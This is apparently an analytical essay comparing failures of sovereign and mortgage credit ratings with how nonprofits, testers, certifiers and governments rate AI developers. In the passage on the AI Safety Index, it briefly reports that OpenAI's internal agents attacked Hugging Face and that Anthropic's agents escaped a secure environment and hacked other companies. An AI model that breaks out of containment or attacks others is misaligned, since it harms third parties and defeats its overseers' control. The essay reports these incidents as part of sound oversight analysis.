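# What failures of sovereign credit ratings teach about third-party ratings of AI developers

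## Credit ratings and the crises in which they failed

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. National governments, companies and legal entities set up to hold home loans all borrow by selling bonds, and few buyers could examine the borrower themselves. Credit rating agencies examine borrowers and summarize their findings as a letter grade. Three firms, Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch Ratings, dominate the industry.

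Organisations outside the AI industry have begun to rate AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier of capability. Like credit agencies, these organisations are raters, meaning outsiders who publish a grade, score, certificate or formal opinion on somebody else. Some lawmakers want to give their ratings legal force, which credit ratings have had for most of a century. Credit agencies have also been badly wrong in public several times, and economists, courts and official inquiries have examined those failures in detail.

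### What a rating means

The agencies define ratings narrowly. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes a rating as an opinion about a borrower's "ability and willingness" to pay. Willingness matters most with governments, because no bankruptcy court can liquidate a country, and a government that could pay sometimes decides not to. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* describes its ratings as forward-looking opinions of relative credit risk, and Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2025) also presents ratings as relative.

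Credit ratings are relative. An agency that rates one borrower AA and another A is asserting that the AA borrower is safer, not promising that a fixed percentage of AA borrowers will default. S&P Global Ratings acknowledges that it has no formula for combining the many aspects of creditworthiness into one symbol. Investors also cannot tell from a rating whether a bond is worth its price. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reports that Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's parent company, told a US inquiry in 2010 that a rating was no "buy, sell or hold recommendation".

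In practice, the distinction between an ordering and a measurement is less clear than those definitions suggest. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) explains that S&P Global Ratings calibrates its methods against stress scenarios, and that its AAA is meant for bonds that could survive a slump as deep as the Great Depression. Moody's publishes a table of "idealized" default probabilities for use as benchmarks in its models. A buyer who took triple-A to mean "almost certain to pay" was reading more into the grade than the agencies' formal definitions supported, but these practices encouraged that reading.

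S&P's scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C, with D for default. SD, for selective default, means the borrower has stopped paying some of its debts but keeps up with others. Pluses and minuses divide most of the letters into smaller steps, called notches. Fitch uses nearly the same letters, while Moody's writes Aaa, Baa and so on. Ratings of BBB-minus and above are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade, or "junk". One notch can matter a great deal at that border, since many laws and investment mandates refer to it. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), an annual study of government ratings, shows Colombia on both sides of the border at the end of 2024, with its peso debt at BBB-minus and its foreign-currency debt at BB-plus.

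Agencies also signal where a grade may go next. An outlook (positive, stable or negative) gives the likely direction over the next year or two. A watch listing, which S&P calls CreditWatch, usually follows a particular event, such as a merger or a disputed election, and indicates a decision within months. Agencies can use these signals to express doubt without changing the grade, which matters when critics and defenders argue over whether a downgrade came late.

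A rating committee votes on the grade after a lead analyst has studied the accounts, met the borrower's managers or finance ministry, and made a recommendation. Some of the evidence is confidential. Fitch Ratings notes that its forecasts may draw on management projections it cannot disclose. Outsiders who read the published method and grade may therefore still be unable to reconstruct how one led to the other.

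### How three firms came to dominate

John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds. Poor's followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924, and Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* recounts that these firms sold manuals of ratings to investors, so the people who used the ratings paid for them. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging borrowers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and the ratings became free to read.

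Regulators had meanwhile begun writing ratings into their rules, and from 1975 the US government formally recognised certain agencies for this purpose, which made it hard for new agencies to enter the market. Reputation and scale would probably have kept the number of agencies small anyway. According to the US Senate investigation published as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the big three by some accounts issue about 98% of all ratings and collect 90% of the revenue.

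Credit ratings have more than one audience. Of roughly $14 trillion in US corporate bonds, households and nonprofits hold only $937 billion directly, Mandel reports; mutual funds, insurers and other intermediaries own most of the rest. A fund manager uses ratings to judge the bonds. Savers and regulators then use the same ratings to judge the fund manager, who has his own reasons to make the portfolio look safe. Savers depend on the ratings much more heavily than the fund manager does, because they can't check the agency's work, as he could with enough money.

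### Government bonds and structured products

When a national government issues a bond, it promises to pay interest on the sum it borrows and return the principal on a set date. A sovereign rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the government is to keep that promise. Each rating covers a single borrower with a tax system, a central bank and an electorate, and few other borrowers are like it. S&P Global Ratings reports that it rated three governments at the start of 1975 and 136 at the start of 2024. It grades debts in local and foreign currency separately, because a government has powers over its own currency that it lacks over foreign ones.

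To create a structured product, a bank gathers several thousand loans, such as home mortgages, and places them in a legal shell. The shell sells bonds to investors and pays them from the borrowers' monthly instalments. The bonds come in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first and holders of the bottom tranche last, so when homeowners stop paying, the bottom tranche takes losses before any other. A pool of quite risky loans can therefore support some bonds that deserve a high rating.

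Middling tranches, rated around BBB, were hard to sell, so bankers then repeated the process with them. They pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage deals into a new shell, cut the payments into tranches again, and called the result a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to find the causes of the crash, quotes a banker who said the industry "created the investor" for these tranches. The agencies agreed to rate most of the CDO securities triple-A because they reasoned that losses in different parts of the pool would not happen together.

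Rating a country differs from rating a CDO. France exists whether or not anyone rates it, and its finance ministry cannot redesign the country to suit S&P's criteria. A CDO's designers could choose the loans and the size of each tranche with the grade in mind. The agencies issued guidelines on both, in what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes as close consultation with the banks selling the deal. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) calculated in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that by December 2008 structured products such as CDOs made up more than $11 trillion of outstanding US bonds, or 35% of the total, and that more than half of those Moody's rated carried its top grade.

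### Who pays

Issuers of structured products paid rating agencies large fees. Some CDO ratings cost up to $750,000, according to *Statement by Commissioner Kara M Stein on Credit Rating Agencies*. Stein, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, added that revenue from structured deals tripled at one leading agency and quadrupled at another between 2002 and 2006. Phil Angelides, the inquiry's chairman, said at the hearing covered by HuffPost that Moody's revenue from such deals grew by 523% from 1998 to 2007. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group rating CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, testified there that his group alone brought in more than a fifth of the agency's rating revenue in the first half of 2007. The agencies also had repeat customers, because large investment banks assembled many deals and each needed ratings, usually from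 at least two agencies.

Rating governments brings in little income by comparison. Many sovereign ratings are unsolicited, meaning that the government neither asked for the rating nor paid for it. S&P labelled its rating of the United States as unsolicited when it removed the country's AAA in August 2011. Other governments do pay, but public figures on those fees are scarce, so the total can only be estimated roughly. S&P rated 113 governments at the start of 2007. If each had paid the highest fee charged for rating a CDO, the total would have been about $85 million, while Moody's, a firm of similar standing, took in $2.2 billion that year. Sovereign ratings do bring the agencies prestige and attention, and a government's grade often serves as a reference point for grading that country's banks and companies.

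Given this difference in payment, fees cannot explain every failure of credit ratings, because sovereign ratings failed too. Grades on mortgage securities were too high from the day of issue, in a market where the rated party chose and paid the rater. The main complaints about sovereign grades are that agencies changed them late, changed many at once, and in doing so may have deepened the crises they were describing. The causes overlap, since the same firms rated both and regulators relied on both sets of grades, but the two failures carry different warnings for AI. A rater that takes AI developers' money runs the risk that damaged the mortgage ratings, and refusing the money would still leave it exposed to the problems of sovereign ratings.

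### Three failures

- 1997–1998, East Asia. Currencies and banks collapsed from Thailand to South Korea. S&P ended 1998 with lower grades on 16.2% of the governments it had rated at the start of that year.
- 2007–2008, US mortgage securities. Moody's had rated $869 billion of mortgage securities triple-A in 2006. It went on to downgrade 83% of them.
- 2010–2012, the euro area. Investors lost confidence in the debts of Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. In 2011 S&P lowered 20.3% of the governments it rated, the largest share since 1983, when it rated only 13.

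The sovereign percentages come from S&P Global Ratings and cover the whole world, so the 12 governments behind the 1998 figure and the 26 behind the 2011 figure were not all caught up in the regional crisis. They also compare grades on the first and last day of each year, so a government that S&P cut four times in twelve months counts once. The percentages do show that downgrades were concentrated in certain years. In 1997, the year the Thai baht collapsed, the share was only 6.5%. Showing that the agencies were late requires comparing the date of each downgrade with events in that country.

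Angelides told a hearing covered by HuffPost that Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone, more than thirty every working day. By comparison, six American companies held that grade in early 2010. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the agencies' failures were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, thin staffing despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. The same report also condemned lenders, banks and the Federal Reserve, and four of the ten commissioners declined to endorse it. Warren Buffett, whose company was Moody's largest shareholder, gave the inquiry a milder explanation, that nearly everyone in America had believed house prices could not fall steeply. He had an interest in saying so, but many regulators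 also missed the danger, which greed alone does not easily explain.

A security can also be downgraded without losing money. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked what privately issued US mortgage securities paid out through the end of 2013. Those rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average, far less than the downgrades would suggest; Stein put the share of triple-A subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 that later fell to junk at over 90%. Ospina and Uhlig's data exclude the CDOs built from mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted those CDOs among the worst assets of the crisis. An average loss of 2.3% is also large for a bond whose holders expected to lose nothing. Many holders had borrowed against these securities or could keep only highly rated ones, so the downgrade hurt them immediately, regardless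 of what homeowners eventually paid.

### The agencies' long-run record

The agencies have a serious defence based on decades of data. Each year they publish studies of how many borrowers with each grade later defaulted. The table gives S&P Global Ratings' results for governments' foreign-currency debt from 1975 to 2024.

| Starting grade | Defaulted within one year | Defaulted within three years |
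|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0% | 0.21% |
| BBB | 0.17% | 1.48% |
| BB | 0.34% | 1.84% |
| B | 2.62% | 10.62% |
| CCC/CC | 31.25% | 46.88% |

Governments with lower ratings defaulted more often at every step of the scale. Over fifteen years, that order still holds at the top, with no defaults among governments rated AAA and a default rate of 14.29% among those rated BB. Companies show much the same pattern. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of that year, all but one were speculative grade and 97 were already in the CCC and C grades, according to the corporate edition of the study, S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

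S&P summarizes such tables with the Gini ratio, which measures how close the ratings came to a perfect ranking. A score of 100% would mean that every borrower that defaulted had been rated below every borrower that kept paying, and 0% would mean that the ratings carried no information. For governments' foreign-currency ratings, the average score is 90.2% over one year, 80.9% over three, 77.4% over five and 71.1% over ten. The ten-year score is still far better than chance, and it is more relevant to a buyer who plans to hold a government bond to maturity, because ten years is a common term for these bonds.

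Although the agencies produced these studies themselves, they had little room to invent results because the defaults are public events and the grades were on record beforehand. However, sovereign defaults are rare, so the figures for the better grades rest on a handful of countries. The gap in default rates between BBB and BB over three years is tiny, even though the investment-grade boundary lies between them. A one-year score also does little to penalize late downgrades. An agency that keeps a government at A for a decade and cuts it to CCC a little over a year before it defaults will score very well, even though investors who bought during that decade will fare poorly.

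Mandel, who defends the issuer-pays system, pooled Moody's and S&P data on mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006 and found that even among these securities, the ones with higher grades defaulted less often over the following ten years. He takes this as evidence that the ratings carried a useful signal. They did, in the narrow sense that they ranked the securities by risk, which is all the agencies claim for them. But a ranking can be correct when every grade in it is too generous, and a correct ranking did not protect a pension fund that bought triple-A securities for safety.

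The default record for governments also leaves out some crises. S&P's table shows no foreign-currency default by a rated government in 1997, 1998 or 2011. Most of the governments at the centre of the crises in those years went through bailouts, recessions and repeated downgrades but kept paying their bondholders. A study that counts only defaults therefore reveals almost nothing about two of the three failures listed above.

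## Who rates AI developers and how

The three big credit agencies have similar rating scales, methods and customers, but the organisations that rate AI developers have far less in common. In late 2026 they include a campaigning nonprofit, university researchers, small testing companies, a start-up that runs a certification scheme and two government bodies. Which of the credit agencies' failures a rater could repeat depends mainly on who selects it, who pays it, what it can examine that the public cannot, and what it publishes.

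Credit agencies rate some AI developers too, but only as borrowers. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, sell bonds, which the agencies grade. A developer could be almost certain to repay its lenders and still release dangerous models, because any harm would fall mostly on people who had never lent it money. Bondholders have a financial reason to worry about safety only when lawsuits, fines or lost customers could threaten repayment.

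### Unsolicited indices

Several groups grade AI developers without being asked or paid by them. The broadest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The index covers topics ranging from corporate structure to military contracts.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the frameworks of 12 companies. According to Semafor's report on the July 2025 round, a company scores 0% on a criterion its framework never mentions and 100% if its measures are exemplary. Scores are low, and most developers could raise theirs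 a great deal by copying competitors. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 51%, almost three times the median. SaferAI ran its first round in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. The ratings concern what companies commit to on paper, so a developer that wrote a careful framework and then ignored it could still score well.

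Researchers at Stanford University score AI developers on disclosure, which is easier to observe than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual project, scored companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as their training data and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford University (2025) reports that the new edition covers 13 companies and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral's from 55 to 18.

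Some of that fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed their indicators for the first time and set a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 48, so they account for about eight of the eighteen points. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, which shows that developers can score well if they want to. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, because no industry-wide incentive pushes them all the same way.

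Projects of this kind start and stop easily. Zach Stein-Perlman built two trackers of developers' safety work, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and the Future of Life Institute dates the last updates of both to September 2025. New trackers keep appearing, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described one in early December that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had the worst results. That tracker rates models, while the older indices rate companies. Credit agencies similarly grade a borrower and its individual bonds separately.

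### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition, for summer 2026, in July. In early December it still featured that edition among its recent projects and listed no newer one.

Its staff began with a list of 37 indicators in six domains, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
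- Current Harms (9): benchmark results, safety incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's written plan for managing risk.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): corporate structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying.

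The two new indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, both belong to Current Harms.

Next the staff chose nine companies. They consulted the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, looked for continued investment in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's research ambitions.

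The staff then gathered evidence on each indicator from technical documentation, research papers, company policies, news reports and other groups' benchmarks. On 20 April they also emailed the companies 35 survey questions, mostly about matters companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outsiders test their models. Five companies replied. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well developers protect their models from theft, because they disclose so little about it.

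The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it the same day to seven outside reviewers: six academics and the head of an advocacy group. The reviewers, who were volunteers, each graded only the domains within their expertise. They gave every company a letter from A+ to F, using a description of what each grade requires. The instructions set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could judge Risk Assessment mainly on tests before release while another gave more credit for rewards to people who report flaws.

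Each letter grade counts as a number on the scale that US universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A developer's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. The institute publishes the reviewers' comments without names and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all seven reviewers gave a C or whether they disagreed and their grades averaged to a C.

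### The summer 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Information Sharing | Existential Safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
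| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | No |

Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is the highest grade in any domain. The grades for existential safety are the lowest. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. They placed these companies ahead of the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers.

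In Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute found three gaps across almost the whole industry. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies had also done too little to examine the risks of letting their own staff use new models.

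Some of the letter grades depend on tiny differences in score. A C+ begins at 2.3 on the university scale and a D- at 0.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI failed by 0.05. The top scores have risen only slightly from a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Yet the 2026 reviewers complained that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The overall scores don't show this change, which the reviewers considered the most troubling of the year.

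The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. This is partly because completing the survey is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing, and the answers gave reviewers evidence on several others. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. But the reviewers also marked xAI down for other reasons, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. A company with few safety practices also has little to gain from answering questions about them. The rankings therefore don't show how much of a company's low score is due to skipping the survey rather than to poor safety practices.

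Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some merit for indicators about safeguards that only the operator of a service can maintain, but it is much weaker where Mistral lost marks for publishing no safety framework, which a developer can write however it distributes its models. Alibaba also releases open-weight models and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

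eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advises business customers to treat the index as a guide to how a supplier governs itself, because the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The scores also go out of date quickly. In July, a few weeks after the index's evidence cutoff, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had also broken out of a supposedly secure environment and hacked other companies, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. OpenAI and Anthropic had received the highest grades, and five months later their grades had not changed.

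### Testers who work by agreement with developers

Outside specialists test many models before they are released to the public. Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, while METR tests whether models can automate AI research or escape human control. SecureBio tests biological knowledge, and Irregular tests hacking skills. None of them can begin until the developer provides the model, so in practice the developer selects its testers. The terms are known mainly from the developers' side, through survey answers that the Future of Life Institute published.

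OpenAI listed five outside testers for GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio. Google DeepMind named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Meta's list was the longest, with eight organisations including Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and the accounting firm Deloitte. Anthropic named only a British government institute and referred to its own published documents for the rest. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests. Apollo worked for three of the five companies that replied. The same few names recur because the field is small, and the testers have few possible customers.

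In the survey, four companies said they had commissioned tests from testers with no financial or governance ties to them. OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies as having no financial ties to it, but listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. It also gives all outside testers free credits for running its models, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time and said the payments never depend on their conclusions. No one outside the two companies can check how reliable these assurances are, and credit agencies gave similar ones about fees and grades.

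Testers see far more than the compilers of an index do. OpenAI gave some testers a version of GPT-5.5 without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's visible reasoning. Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. No developer reported granting the two deeper levels of access listed in the survey, which were permission to retrain the model freely and direct access to its internal workings. The longest continuous access any developer reported was between two and three weeks. At OpenAI, outside tests finished only after staff across the company had begun using the model, which was too late to catch a danger in its early internal use.

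AI developers can limit what outside testers publish. OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements covering the period before a model's release, and they need the company's approval to publish findings from that period. After release, they may test the model again and publish freely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over their own system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. Developers do not necessarily use this control to censor testers. METR, for example, stated that OpenAI's review of one report it published changed none of the report's conclusions. But readers of a system card see only what the developer and tester agreed to print, and cannot tell what either left out.

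Testers can decline work. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but did not evaluate it directly. According to OpenAI, METR was short of capacity and preferred to concentrate on a longer pilot project with the company, in which it will assess risks at regular intervals instead of before each launch. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that thin staffing was one of the faults of the credit agencies, which rated deals anyway. Declining work is more honest than rating without enough staff, but it leaves the model without that tester's evaluation.

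### Certification schemes

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. To show customers that its agent meets the standard, a business applies for a certificate and submits the agent to an audit and technical tests. Most applicants build products on top of other companies' models, so a certificate is usually not a rating of a model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

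Applicants start the process, and the public usually hears only about those who pass. A list of certified products therefore does not show how many applicants failed or withdrew. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also links its certificate to insurance, which gives it an unusual incentive. An insurer may have to pay for damage caused by an agent it covers, while a credit agency that rated a bad bond triple-A had already collected its fee. How strongly this encourages strict certification depends on who bears the losses under the policy.

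Frontier developers do not yet have a widely accepted certificate of this kind. Anthropic's safety framework provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and its compliance with its own procedures, but a Future of Life Institute reviewer found "no independent audit" there. Some lawmakers want to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do such assessments.

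### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models before release. Both examined early versions of GPT-5.5 for skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the UK institute also received prototypes of the model's safeguards, the design of the system that monitors for misuse, and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI did not report giving any private tester as much access.

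Developers mostly cooperate with these bodies by agreement, though the US government has shown that it can insist. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, a few days after its public release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed. A credit agency has no equivalent power to block a bond sale, though it can make the bond hard to sell.

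Governments publish much less than they learn about AI models. OpenAI said that some evaluators, such as CAISI and the British institute, prefer not to share their full findings publicly. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and, according to Hiscott and colleagues, decided not to release it. Officials have good reason to be careful with details of how a model could help build a weapon. That reason applies less to the criteria for judging models, and without those criteria nobody outside government can tell whether officials treat developers alike.

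Raters of AI developers with the best access tend to publish the least. Credit agencies examine confidential accounts and publish a grade that anyone can read, but nobody does quite the same for AI developers. The people who have tested unreleased models do not issue grades, and those who publish grades work from public evidence.

### The nearest counterparts in credit

| Type of rater | Who selects it | Who pays | Non-public access | What it publishes | Nearest counterpart in credit |
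|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited index | The rater itself | Donors or a university | None, apart from survey answers | Grades, method and most of the evidence | Unsolicited sovereign rating |
| Tester working by agreement | The developer | Often the developer; some testers take no fee | Models before release, some without safeguards | Findings, often after the developer's review | Rating of a structured product |
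| Certification scheme | The applicant | Usually the applicant | The product and internal records | The certificate | Rating that a company requests for its own bonds |
| Government tester | The government, usually with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Models and the design of safeguards | Selected findings | Bank supervisor |

With unsolicited indices, as with sovereign ratings, the rated party can't choose the rater or block the grade, and the rater earns little or nothing from it. Each index also covers a handful of very different organisations, just as a sovereign analyst covers a limited number of countries, so both rely heavily on judgment. The more likely faults of an index are therefore that it is late, follows other raters, or reflects its compilers' outlook.

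Raters of AI developers have less evidence to work with than sovereign credit analysts do. A sovereign analyst can usually question the finance ministry, and even a secretive government has trade partners, lenders and international bodies that keep their own figures on it. When the Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to nine AI companies, four did not answer. Credit agencies can also test their grades against decades of defaults, while AI risk measurement is still at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts just to set out what rigorous estimates would require.

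Sovereign ratings and ratings of AI developers differ even more in their consequences. Some funds have to sell a government's bonds when it loses its investment grade, but no contract or law required anyone to act when xAI dropped to an F. An index works through embarrassment and persuasion, and there is little evidence that it works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, but he is not a neutral source. One advantage of having no automatic consequences is that a late or mistaken F can't set off a crisis the way a sovereign downgrade can.

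Testers hired by developers are more like the agencies that rated mortgage securities. The developer picks the tester, may pay it, sees the findings first and can change the product before releasing it. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it made very minor training changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. Banks likewise adjusted CDOs while the agencies were still assessing them. Such changes can be proper in AI, because a developer that learns of a weakness should fix it. But the developer may fix only what the test detects, just as a bank could add only enough protection to meet the requirements of an agency's model.

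AI developers have less reason to press testers for a favourable verdict than banks had to press Moody's. A bank could not easily sell a product that failed to get a triple-A rating, whereas a developer can usually release a model whatever a private tester concludes. Z.ai, for example, released its flagship model without commissioning any outside tests. Developers would have much more reason to press testers if a law, an insurer or a large customer began to require a pass.

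## When the rated party chooses and pays the rater

A bank that wanted a triple-A grade for a mortgage security could choose the agency, see the proposed grade before investors did, and decline to buy it. Agencies typically collected their fee only when they published a grade, so one the bank disliked earned them little or nothing. The agencies' standard reply was that no single fee was worth losing investors' trust, because a grade that investors didn't believe would be worthless to the next bank. Economists have modeled both arguments and tested them on ratings going back to the 1970s.

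### The conflict as a calculation

Suppose an agency believes that a security is risky. It earns a fee of 10 if it gives a high grade and nothing if it gives a low one. If investors later discover that the agency inflated the grade, they ignore its ratings, and it loses future income worth 150. When the chance of discovery is 5%, the average loss from inflating is 7.5, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates. When the chance is 10%, the average loss is 15, so the agency grades honestly. It switches at about 6.7%, where the average loss equals the fee.

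*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this comparison. In the model, half of the investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes do. The agency forms a view of an investment, which is usually right, and offers the issuer a report that the issuer can buy or decline. No issuer buys a bad report, because it would only lower the price of its bonds. Investors can catch an inflated grade only when the investment defaults, so the chance of discovery is the accuracy of the agency's view multiplied by the default rate of bad investments. If the agency is right 80% of the time and 12.5% of bad investments default, that chance is 10%. In a boom, when only 6.25% of bad investments default, it falls to 5%, and an agency that was honest before the boom starts to inflate its grades.

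A larger client or a new competitor can have the same effect, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Fee now | Chance of discovery | Future income at stake | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 | 10% | 150 | 15 | Honest grade |
| Boom with few defaults | 10 | 5% | 150 | 7.5 | Inflated grade |
| Client twice as large | 20 | 10% | 150 | 15 | Inflated grade |
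| Competitor takes 40% of future business | 10 | 10% | 90 | 9 | Inflated grade |

Large clients were common in the mortgage market. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of deals examined by the SEC in which 12 banks and lenders arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage securities, and 11 arranged 92% of the CDOs built from them.

The fee also depends on who buys the bonds. Some investors in the model know about the agency's conflict of interest and discount its grades. Others take grades at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on the results. When more investors are trusting, a high grade is worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it. More accurate rating methods don't reliably reduce grade inflation, because they make inflated grades easier to expose but also make high grades more valuable, which raises the reward for inflating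 them.

The model assumes that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. This assumption favors the reputation argument, because real investors seldom can. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in 2008 that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate the severity of the crisis. An agency that had deliberately inflated its grades could have given the same explanation.

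High profits may not give a rating agency enough reason to protect its reputation. By 2008, Moody's operating margins had been above 50% for six years, several times those of Exxon Mobil, so it had a lot to lose if investors stopped trusting it. But in the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates its ratings every time. Investors believe a trusted agency's inflated ratings, so the agency can build trust with accurate ratings and then profit from inflated ones.

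As evidence, Mathis and colleagues cite a rise in the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA over the eight years before their study. Their theory predicts such a rise, but the share would also have risen if the agencies had sincerely believed that house prices would keep climbing.

### Shopping among honest raters

Published grades can be too high even if no agency inflates them. Suppose two honest agencies rate the same security. Each is equally likely to rate it one notch too high or one notch too low, and their errors are independent. The issuer sees both grades and publishes only the higher one. Both agencies err low together only a quarter of the time, so the published grade is a notch too high three times out of four, and half a notch too high on average. If the security is so complicated that each agency is typically off by three notches, the published grade is a notch and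 a half too high on average.

In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism, known as rating shopping, to explain the timing of the failure. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s and could have shopped all along, yet the inflated ratings that ended in mass downgrades appeared only in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp attributed the change to more complex securities. Honest agencies nearly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by choosing between them. The agencies disagree more about complex securities, which gives the issuer a wider range of grades to pick from.

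Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies had looked at a deal, but in the mortgage market they usually didn't. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that investors could not see which agencies had examined a deal without being hired. Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two agencies can therefore work worse than a market with one. A second opinion informs investors if they see it, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a grade it likes.

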